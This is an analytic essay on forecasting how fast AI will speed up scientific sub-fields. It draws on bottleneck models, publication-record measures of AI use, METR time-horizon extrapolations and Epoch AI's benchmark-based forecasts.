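| **Cognitive work 100 times faster** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With current AI the project goes about 1.8 times faster, and with the most advanced AI about 10 times. In the latter case, waiting for biological processes takes up 3 of the remaining 3.6 months. AI that did all the cognitive work almost instantly but had no robots would still cut the project to a third of its original length.

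Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight researchers who had led studies published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Their projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the invented one, though the split between cognitive and physical work was similar. Most of the researchers thought the upper bounds were too high for the central parts of science. All seven who answered said so for designing experiments, and seven of eight did for carrying them out and for generating hypotheses. They found a 100-fold speed-up more plausible for writing papers and getting ethical approval. The survey showed them the published speed-ups before they answered, which may have raised their estimates.

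They disagreed about what would slow research down. Their ratings of biological and physical time limits ranged from insignificant to crucial, presumably because their projects differed. The only factor that all eight rated as at least a moderate limit was how quickly the scientific community could absorb the new tools. One of them said of the estimates, "expect to be wrong about most of them."

The survey also shows a weakness in the model, which counts publication as cognitive work that AI could do 100 times faster. Publication took the eight projects almost 14 months on average. With every task at its upper bound and no waiting for biological processes, the average project would go about 55 times faster, but only about 5 times faster if publication took as long as it does now. Much of that time is spent waiting. One study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite put peer review at 17 weeks,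 and another found that a reviewer spends about six hours on each round. Journals could shorten the wait, but a better AI model wouldn't do so by itself. Publication delays matter less for a forecast about discoveries than for one about journal papers, because other scientists can use a finding as soon as its discoverers post a preprint.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law treats the steps as fixed, so more thinking doesn't reduce the number of experiments a project needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) disputes this, arguing that after AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, even though experiments are scarce. AI systems could get more out of existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments.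 Because good experiments would be so valuable, people would also build more laboratories and move from desk work to lab work to staff them.

The essay also argues that a few fast fields alone could produce the century of progress, even if medicine did not advance. That may be true, but it doesn't help forecast medicine, and the essay itself predicts less explosive progress in drug development than in mathematics.

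The essay's numbers appear to leave plenty of room for bottlenecks. Making a century of progress in a decade would require roughly 1,000 times as much research effort, which the essay raises to 10,000 times to allow for experiments and equipment. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches people, 1,000 times more than required.

How much of this margin is real depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. Between zero and one, extra thinking helps only up to a limit, and at one or above there is no limit to how much it can help.

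The essay's model of physical limits assumes an elasticity of one. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, so with experiments held constant, 1,000 times as much thinking yields 1,000^0.7, or about 126, times as much research effort. The 0.7 is labour's share of American research spending, which doesn't show whether researchers' thinking could replace an experiment. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, makes a similar assumption when he multiplies the productivity of four stages: questions, ideas, designs and testing. He warns that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole, but in his formula a tenfold gain in ideas fully offsets a tenfold loss in testing.

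A lower elasticity limits how much computing power can raise research output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI can do some tasks and only people can do the others. If only people can do 10% of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited computing power raises output at most 100-fold. As the elasticity approaches zero, the limit falls to 10-fold, the same as under Amdahl's law when 10% of a project is waiting. Amdahl's law is therefore the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, and raising the elasticity from zero to 0.5 makes the limit ten times higher.

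Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research, where experiments are computer runs. They looked at how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thinking easily replaces computing. But the best AI models had also grown, so an experiment at close to their size needed far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

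They had only 27 yearly observations and, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Better data might settle the question for AI companies, but it wouldn't show whether thinking can replace experiments on mice.

The strongest evidence against the essay's confidence is in one of its footnotes, which considers a case where AI systems quickly finish all the work they can do in parallel and then have to wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. In that case, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. A century of progress in a decade requires 15% a year, so the margin of 1,000 almost disappears, and the calculation doesn't account for the fact that new ideas tend to get harder to find. The essay concedes that "the case no longer seems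 clear".

The bottleneck argument has a weak point too, because researchers don't need every experiment they do. One of the eight respondents in the biomedical survey recalled a project that spent 12 months of laboratory work optimising the wrong thing. Better judgement could have saved that time, though the respondent wasn't sure that AI would have noticed the mistake. Another respondent had to take blood from 200 people, which better judgement would not have made faster.

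The formula can show how much substitution the optimists need. In the example with 10% waiting, if AI chose experiments so well that the project needed half as many, both the physical work and the waiting would halve, and the speed-up would rise from about 8 to about 16. To get back to 40, AI would have to reach the same result with about a sixth of the experiments. Some researchers project savings of this size. One paper in the biomedical review projects a 5- to 20-fold gain in materials and molecular discovery from letting software choose each experiment based on the results of the last. But that paper is also one of the sources for the 25-fold bound on physical work, so adding its savings on top of that bound may count them twice.

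In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) explains why there should be a limit to how far reasoning can replace experiments. Better reasoning makes it easier to choose and analyse experiments, he argues, but a model can't use a measurement nobody has made. He imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations cut these to 40, the programme makes six, and the instrument schedule has room for two. Reasoning has replaced thousands of experiments in this example, but the pace of the last step still depends on the instrument schedule.

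The evidence so far fits both theories. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records between January and early October 2026 in a public table of the largest known graphs of certain kinds, a problem that mathematicians can work on and check entirely by computer. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the burst. Even if AI did cause it, that wouldn't favor either theory, because both predict that such fields will speed up first. Evidence that favors one over the other would have to come from bench work, such as a fall in the number of experiments per accepted result in cell biology.

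### From a speed-up to a timing window

To turn a speed-up into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate when AI will be that fast and how much research remains. Suppose that at the start of 2030 a sub-field is 20 years from some result at the usual pace. If AI doubled the pace from then on, the result would come in 2040. At 8 times the pace it would come in the middle of 2032, and at 40 times in the middle of 2030. The difference between 8 and 40 times, which depends on the waiting, therefore moves the date by only two years, while the difference between 2 and 8 times moves it by more than seven.

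Each step also needs its own forecast window. The table below shows how someone might forecast an imaginary branch of drug research. The first and last rows use the task threshold.

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts at desk-based work | 2027 | 2030 | 2038 |
| Regulators approve a drug for which AI did the desk-based work | 2036 | 2039 | 2047 |
| AI and robots match experts at bench work | 2032 | 2042 | 2065 |

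The second row adds nine years to each date in the first. One year is for laboratory work, which is about how long the three-year project takes when AI speeds up only its cognitive part. The other eight are an assumed allowance for clinical trials and approval. The second row's 50% date is earlier than the third row's because people can do the bench work while AI does the rest. Epoch AI has low expectations for drugs on sale by 2030 because of this kind of delay. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for fixed lags of a few years before extra research effort leads to new technology.

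Adding exactly nine years treats the lag as certain, which makes the range in the second row too narrow. Most drug candidates fail in trials, so the first approval could come much later. Parts of the lag could also shrink. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could find suitable patients by searching health records, which would shorten recruitment but not follow-up. Waiting for the second row to resolve would be a slow way to check the first, because a drug approved in 2039 would mostly be evidence of what AI could do in 2030.

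## Publication records: which sub-fields already use AI

Rating a field's features and estimating how much AI speeds up each step depend heavily on judgement. Researchers can instead measure AI use from published papers, which record what scientists did in almost every sub-field. They take a catalogue that sorts papers by topic, choose words that indicate AI use, and count those words in each topic.

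Which sub-fields appear to use AI depends on how finely the catalogue divides science. *Exploring AI Methods in Biology Research*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts biology papers into research clusters and lists the AI tasks in each. Some of the clusters with a lot of AI but little image analysis concern single-cell RNA sequencing, drug discovery and protein function prediction. Clusters like these are close to sub-fields, whereas a category such as "biotechnology" mixes many kinds of data.

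### Counting phrases from AI papers

One of the broadest maps is by Gao and Wang (2024), in *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*. They scored 19 disciplines and 292 fields within them, using 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019. Their preprint, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), used 87.6 million. They calculated a field's direct use of AI in four steps:

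1. They took the papers that the catalogue files under five AI topics, such as machine learning and computer vision.
2. From the titles and abstracts they extracted AI phrases of two or three words, such as "deep learning", and worked out how often each appears per AI paper.
3. They worked out how often the same phrases appear per paper in the field in a given year.
4. They multiplied the two frequencies for each phrase and added up the results.

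Suppose AI papers use "deep learning" 0.5 times per paper on average and "pattern recognition" 0.2 times. A field whose papers use them 0.10 and 0.05 times scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06. If the field's two frequencies were swapped, it would score 0.045, because "pattern recognition" is less common in AI papers. Computer science's score rose from 0.5% in 2000 to 1.3% in 2019, but the score is an index, so this doesn't mean that 1.3% of its papers used AI.

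Scores rose in most disciplines, and sharply after 2015. To see whether new AI techniques explained the rise, Gao and Wang recalculated the scores using only AI phrases from before 2015. The actual 2019 scores were on average 22% higher than the recalculated ones, so scientists in many disciplines had taken up new techniques within about four years.

### Matching a field's tasks with AI's abilities

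Measuring direct use misses fields where AI would help but few people have tried it, so Gao and Wang added a score for potential benefit. They collected verb–noun pairs, such as "predict structure", from the titles of AI papers and US AI patents, and treated them as a list of what AI can do. They took the pairs in a field's paper titles as a list of its tasks, gave less weight to pairs common across all fields, and measured how much the two lists overlapped.

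Suppose 60% of the AI pairs are "extract feature" and 40% are "detect object". In some field, 10% of the pairs are "extract feature", 20% are "detect object", and the rest match neither. The overlap is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. Gao and Wang divide this by AI's overlap with itself, which is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the field scores about 0.27. A field with the same mix as AI would score 1.

Titles are a rough guide to what researchers do. In Gao and Wang's illustration of the method, biology's tasks include "regulate pathway" and "inhibit proliferation", but molecules do these things in cells, and the biologist's task is to find out whether they do. Similarly, an AI paper on detecting objects shows that someone worked on the task, but not that AI does it as well as a person. The score measures how similar two lists of topics are. It has no human baseline, so it can't show whether AI has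 reached any of the arrival thresholds.

### Which fields score highest

Outside computer science, nuclear medicine had the highest potential benefit from AI in 2019, followed by industrial engineering, control engineering, process engineering and remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft. Nuclear medicine and remote sensing depend on images, as did much of AI at the time. About half of the ten AI abilities that Gao and Wang track over the years, such as "detect object" and "process image", involve images. The order might be different with today's language models.

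Scores also vary widely within a discipline. Medicine does not rank near the top, but nuclear medicine, optometry and medical physics score highly. Sociology and economics make little use of AI overall, yet each has fields that use it a lot. In biology, the top ten fields for potential benefit include computational biology, as theory would suggest, but also fisheries, agronomy and horticulture.

Disciplines differ a lot in direct use but only slightly in potential benefit. But when Gao and Wang ranked individual fields by each score, the two rankings nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). They take this as a sign that the measures are consistent. The match may also be partly circular, because a paper called "Deep learning to detect objects in lung scans" would raise both scores for its field.

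Fields where the scores disagree are more useful to a forecaster. The preprint lists nuclear engineering, biotechnology, petrology (the study of rocks), inorganic chemistry and business administration as fields with especially large gaps. If a field's potential benefit from AI is much higher than its use of AI, and the benefit score measures a real opportunity, use should have grown unusually fast there after 2019. Gao and Wang's data end too early to test this.

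A field may also score low on AI use because its researchers know few computer scientists, even if its problems suit AI. Outside computer science, field experts wrote 42% of multi-author AI papers without a computer scientist and another 33% with one. Collaborations with computer scientists were more common in disciplines that used AI more.

### Teaching a model to find AI papers

A list of phrases can miss AI research that uses other words. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods rather than use them.

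In their preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues first trained the model on 26,165 papers from eight AI journals and conferences and 291,035 random papers from elsewhere. They then used it to find other journals and conferences that publish mostly AI research, and trained it again on those. To check the results, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts for each, and agreed almost perfectly with each other. The model's F1-score, which combines the share of AI papers it finds with how often it is right when it flags one, was 0.875 out of 1.

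The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. When AI papers are this rare, even a low error rate matters. If the model wrongly flagged one in every 500 non-AI papers, about 82,000 of the flagged papers would be mistakes. The label is also broad, since the most common methods in the flagged papers include principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901.

The share of AI papers grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025. Both shares were close to zero in 1980, so biology's faster growth doesn't show that biologists now use AI more than geologists do.

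Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Even if AI caused the whole gain, people still directed the research, so the gain doesn't measure how close AI is to the whole-process threshold.

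### Narrower topics and richer data

To measure how widely research ranges, Hao and colleagues used a model that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together. For a batch of papers, they measured the distance from the average point to the farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields.

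Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. They write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison doesn't establish this. AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so science as a whole may cover as many topics as before. The researchers also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They conclude that AI research tends to gather around known problems instead of opening up new ones.

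AI use in a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority, but the availability of data seemed to be a major factor. This fits the theory that data abundance helps determine which fields use AI first.

The evidence for that theory is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Most of the period predates language models, and methods such as image-recognition networks are of little use without a large dataset, so scientists could hardly have used them on topics without one. Language models are already trained on general text and may spread differently. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the years since ChatGPT, but describe this analysis as preliminary. It is also possible that few scientists changed topic, and that those who already had large datasets were the first to adopt AI.

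### Language models are harder to count

Scientists can use a language model throughout a project without mentioning it in the title or abstract, so another way to measure use is to count the authors who say they used one. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that authors acknowledged using a language model in 17% of biology preprints, almost as often as they acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

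An acknowledgement is good evidence that the authors used AI, but they may well have used it even if the paper doesn't mention it. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* describes an analysis of more than a million papers by Yi Bu and Yongyuan He of Peking University. Most of the papers with signs of AI-written text did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy on AI.

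Other researchers look for words that language models overuse. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimates in this way that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such wording by the end of 2025. The three ways of counting give very different answers for overlapping parts of science:

| Source | What counts as using AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
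| Hao and colleagues | The title or abstract shows that the research used AI | Six natural sciences, 1980–2025 | 0.75% |
| Abrishami | The authors acknowledge using a language model | Biology preprints | 17% |
| Kobak | The wording suggests help from a language model | Open-access biomedical papers, end of 2025 | 89% |

The first figure is low partly because it averages over 45 years. The measures also capture different things, and Kobak's mostly captures the use of AI for writing. He estimates that authors used language models for 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Bu and He found more signs of AI text in papers from countries where English is not the main language, so a field could rank high on this measure because of where its authors live.

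*What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by a journal editor, describes another weakness of estimates based on wording. A recent preprint estimates that over half of new astronomy papers had help from a language model. Such an estimate depends on how often certain words would appear if language models didn't exist. Nobody has been able to observe this since November 2022, so researchers have to model it, and the result depends on how they model it. The editor adds that much of the increase in submissions to the *Open Journal of Astrophysics* consists of plausible but flawed papers produced quickly with AI. A rise in AI use can therefore come from bad research as well as good.

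Authors' statements about what AI contributed are more useful to a forecaster. According to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors disclosing AI use more often, but the 6% is a closer measure of the result threshold than any count of phrases, because it is based on what authors say AI contributed to a finding.

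### From a map to a forecast

AlphaFold is the best example in support of Gao and Wang's map. The catalogue lists the AlphaFold paper under a field called "biological system", which ranked first in biology for potential benefit and seventh among all fields outside computer science. The data end in 2019, a year before AlphaFold's breakthrough, so the map seems to have identified the right field in advance.

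This success is less impressive than it seems. Gao and Wang noticed the match afterwards, and "biological system" is a much broader category than protein structure. The category's rank also depends on the details of the analysis, since it came fifth in the preprint. Most importantly, it ranked first in biology consistently from 2000 to 2019, so forecasters using the map in 2000 would have had the same reason to expect a breakthrough as those using it in 2019.

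High use of AI in a sub-field is evidence that people are trying it there, but it doesn't show that AI is better than experts. A specialist may let AI outline the tumour on every scan and still have to correct most of the outlines. AI can also match experts at a task while few of them use it, because they lack training or don't trust it. Where people do try AI, their use may bring the data and tests that later help it improve.

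Neither Gao and Wang nor Hao and colleagues attach dates to their results. To estimate dates, a forecaster would need many sub-fields where AI had already reached the same threshold, along with their scores from the years before. If AI usually reached the threshold about five years after a sub-field's score passed some level, the forecaster could use the score to estimate a timing window. A few famous successes wouldn't be enough, because they leave out the sub-fields where AI use was just as high but AI still fell short.

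In the meantime, acknowledgements can at least settle a narrower question, such as this one:

> Will Epoch AI report by 31 December 2027 that at least 6% of biology preprints from some month credit AI with a substantial research contribution? If Epoch publishes no such count by then, the question is void.

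## Extrapolating test scores field by field

Publication records show where scientists use AI, but not when it will match human experts. Test scores are easier to turn into dates, because developers run each new model on the same benchmarks and a forecaster can extend the trend. Comparing fields is harder, since 60% on a chemistry test and 60% on a driving test don't show the same level of ability. One solution is to convert both scores into the time people would need to do the same work.

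### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extrapolated AI test scores for software in March 2025. It used each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is calculated. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task, fits a curve to the results, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

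A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success on any one two-hour task can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From software to other fields

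In July 2025 METR extended the method to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reused published scores from nine benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, programming and operating a computer by sight. It used this S-shaped curve, known as a logistic model:

> chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here *h* is the AI system's horizon, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer. The slope, β, is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks.

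With that slope and no guessing, a system with a one-hour horizon completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 12 minutes or less, and 98% only on tasks of about 40 seconds or less. The 40-second figure goes well beyond the evidence. In January 2026, a METR researcher listing the method's limits estimated that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. He also noted that some work isn't worth automating below 98% reliability.

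When METR had scores for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard ones, it could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

In a hypothetical test, a third of the tasks take people 15 minutes, a third take an hour and a third take four hours, and an AI system scores 73% overall. Assuming a slope of 0.6 gives the system a horizon of four hours, but if the true slope is 1.2, its horizon is only 2.8 hours. METR found that the shortcut made this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems with a steep slope, greatly overestimating the best models' horizons. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's.

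Science questions, mathematics contests and software all had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

These results cover little science. The only natural-science test was GPQA Diamond, the set of doctorate-level questions, and the human time for each question came from two experts' timings. The horizon on GPQA Diamond became hard to interpret as AI improved, because the best models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones. METR dropped video questions from its main analysis for the same reason. So the study can't show whether AI is advancing faster in chemistry than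 in physics.

Some of the human times came from Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, who timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, getting 24 right, and estimated the programming times from his own practice for job interviews. The self-driving figures came from drivers' reports of how far they travelled before taking over, and drivers may use the system mainly where they expect it to work well. METR thought that Tesla was probably far behind its rival Waymo, so the 20 months may describe Tesla's progress better than progress in self-driving as a whole.

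### From a doubling time to a timing window

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, one formula turns it into a date:

> months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

A working month is 167 hours, or about 10,000 minutes. If a field's horizon is 100 minutes, it has to grow 100-fold to reach one month, which takes 6.6 doublings. The table gives the time needed to reach a one-month horizon.

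| Doubling time | Starting from 100 minutes | Starting from 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 27 months | 49 months |
| 6 months | 40 months | 74 months |
| 20 months | 11 years | 20 years |

A field's growth rate affects its forecast date more than its starting point does. If two fields both double every four months, the one that starts 50 times further back reaches expert level less than two years after the other. If both start at 100 minutes but one doubles every 20 months instead of every four, the slower field gets there almost nine years later.

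Time horizons are hard to measure precisely. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A consistent error in those times as large as the differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the recalculation. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

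A forecaster in July 2025 could have used the first three rows for a field with a 100-minute time horizon. Treating the doubling times of two, four and six months as the 10%, 50% and 90% cases gives August 2026, October 2027 and November 2028 as the dates for a one-month horizon. This window is too narrow, because the range of doubling times describes differences between tests and leaves out the chance that the trend stalls. METR's original long-run trend, with a doubling every six or seven months, put the one-month horizon in 2030.

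The uncertainty is much larger for bench work. According to METR's list of limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A one-month horizon would be four years away if physical tasks improved as fast as software, and twenty years away if they improved at the self-driving rate. METR had too few fields with short horizons to know whether such fields catch up or stagnate.

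The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the doubling time while AI was progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range would predict later doublings too early.

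### Newer horizons, and real research tasks

New tasks can change a trend even if the AI models stay the same. When METR enlarged its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. For a field that starts at 100 minutes, the shorter doubling time moves the formula's forecast of a one-month horizon about seven months earlier.

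By May 2026 this task set had also become too easy for the best models. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The table's target, a working month, is ten times longer than that and far outside the range METR could measure.

Growth may also have accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports METR's estimate from November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers AI's general capabilities, which METR studied at Anthropic, not horizons in any science. If those horizons also grew twice as fast, 27 months would become about 13.

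OpenAI has compared its AI agents with its own researchers' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's own estimates for AI research, a desk-based field with unusually quick feedback.

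Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI's real tasks contradicts forecasts based on METR's chart. He says the time horizon for these tasks at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

METR's curve can reconcile the two. If OpenAI's groups stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve through each month's two success rates has a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's pace. But the 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is rough because it uses only two numbers for each month and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the data. Still, it suggests that AI can quickly take on longer tasks without becoming much more reliable, and a laboratory that needs dependable work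 would see the slower trend.

The time horizon is also much shorter than on METR's tasks, where the best models had reached about 16 hours. If both horizons double every four months, this sevenfold gap would delay a forecast by nearly a year.

### Epoch's dates for four fields

Epoch AI's full report *AI in 2030* (September 2025) extrapolates scores directly instead of converting them into working time. For each benchmark, Epoch kept only models that were plausibly the best when they came out. It rescaled their scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve to them over time.

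On an S-curve, scores rise more slowly near the top of a test. If the best score rose from 20% to 50% in one year, a straight line would reach 95% in another 18 months, and an S-curve would take about 25. Epoch's method also works only for tests on which AI has already begun to improve. For example, Epoch thought AI might prove substantial theorems on its own before 2030, but had no scores to extrapolate. AI systems have since solved unpublished research problems, as the First Proof project found.

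| Field | What Epoch forecast | Epoch's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI solves SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real programs | 2026 | OpenAI stopped treating the test as a useful measure in February |
| Software | AI solves RE-Bench, research engineering tasks of about eight hours | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Mathematics | AI solves FrontierMath | As early as 2027 | AI saturated the hardest problems in September 2026 |
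| Molecular biology | AI solves PoseBusters, on how small molecules fit into proteins | "the next few years" | Too vague to score |
| Molecular biology | AI solves ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | By 2030, with large uncertainty | Not yet due |
| Weather | Better predictions, especially of rare events | No test date | Nothing to score |
| Medicine | Few if any approved drugs have benefited from the AI tools of 2025 | By 2030 | Not yet due |

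Epoch's FrontierMath forecast was too slow. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. This was before even Epoch's "as early as" date. Epoch's forecast was still closer than that of the author at 80,000 Hours, who had expected 32% by the end of 2026.

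The two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reduced the set from 50 problems to 43 in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Removing bad problems raises the highest possible score, but it can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

The result also covers only part of what professional mathematicians do. FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, often numbers, and Epoch warned that AI might find some of them by brute force. Mathematicians cited by Epoch expected that an AI able to solve the benchmark would verify calculations, test conjectures and handle routine technical work, while people chose the direction of research.

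The SWE-bench forecast is impossible to score reliably because the benchmark is flawed. When Epoch wrote, the best models scored around 70%. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and these make up about 16% of the whole test, so a perfect programmer might score only 84%. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and a model that remembered the expected answers could score higher than the perfect programmer.

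RE-Bench has a different problem with its ceiling, because nobody knows the highest achievable score. Epoch chose a value from the low end of the plausible range and counted it as 100%. This choice hardly affected the curve while scores were low, but it will matter for judging whether AI has solved the benchmark.

In molecular biology, Epoch found a gap between AI's test scores and its performance in practice. AI was improving steadily on the PoseBusters benchmark, but other researchers' trials suggested that current methods struggled with arbitrary pairs of real proteins. On a more realistic test of small molecules, predictions were barely better than chance. Epoch rated reliability and specialist data as likely obstacles to using AI for molecule prediction. This fits the contrast it drew between drug research and software.

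AI has already made large gains in weather forecasting, a field for which Epoch did not project a date from test scores. Epoch reported that AI already beat traditional methods by 10–30% on variables such as temperature and wind. It then listed the improvements that researchers expected next, such as better hurricane forecasts, instead of fitting a curve, so a reader in 2030 will have no predicted level of performance to compare with the outcome.

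Epoch allows about eight years for drug trials and approval, so a drug that entered trials in late 2026 would reach patients around 2034. About half the candidates fail in each of three phases, so about one in eight passes all three. Epoch also noted that some drugs already count as AI-enabled if the term includes methods older than language models. Anyone scoring this prediction in 2030 will therefore have to define "AI tools" first.

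Most of these forecasts can't be judged yet, and FrontierMath is the only one with a clear result. It shows that Epoch's method was too cautious in a field where answers can be checked quickly and reliably. It provides no evidence about whether the method is also too cautious for laboratory biology.

### Adding human experts to the scale

Epoch's curves estimate when AI will answer nearly every question correctly, which may be long after it passes the experts. To forecast when AI will match experts, a forecaster needs human scores on the same scale. A single test is a poor scale because it can't distinguish a very good model from an even better one when both score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks into one scale, on which each AI model has a capability and each benchmark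 has a difficulty.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, a research post from early 2026, added people to this scale by treating groups of people as AI models. On technical and scientific tests, experts in their own field got a capability of 2.54, just below GPT-5's 2.81, and top performers got 4.53. The lab concluded that AI had passed the experts in 2025. By extending a straight line, it projected that AI would reach the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

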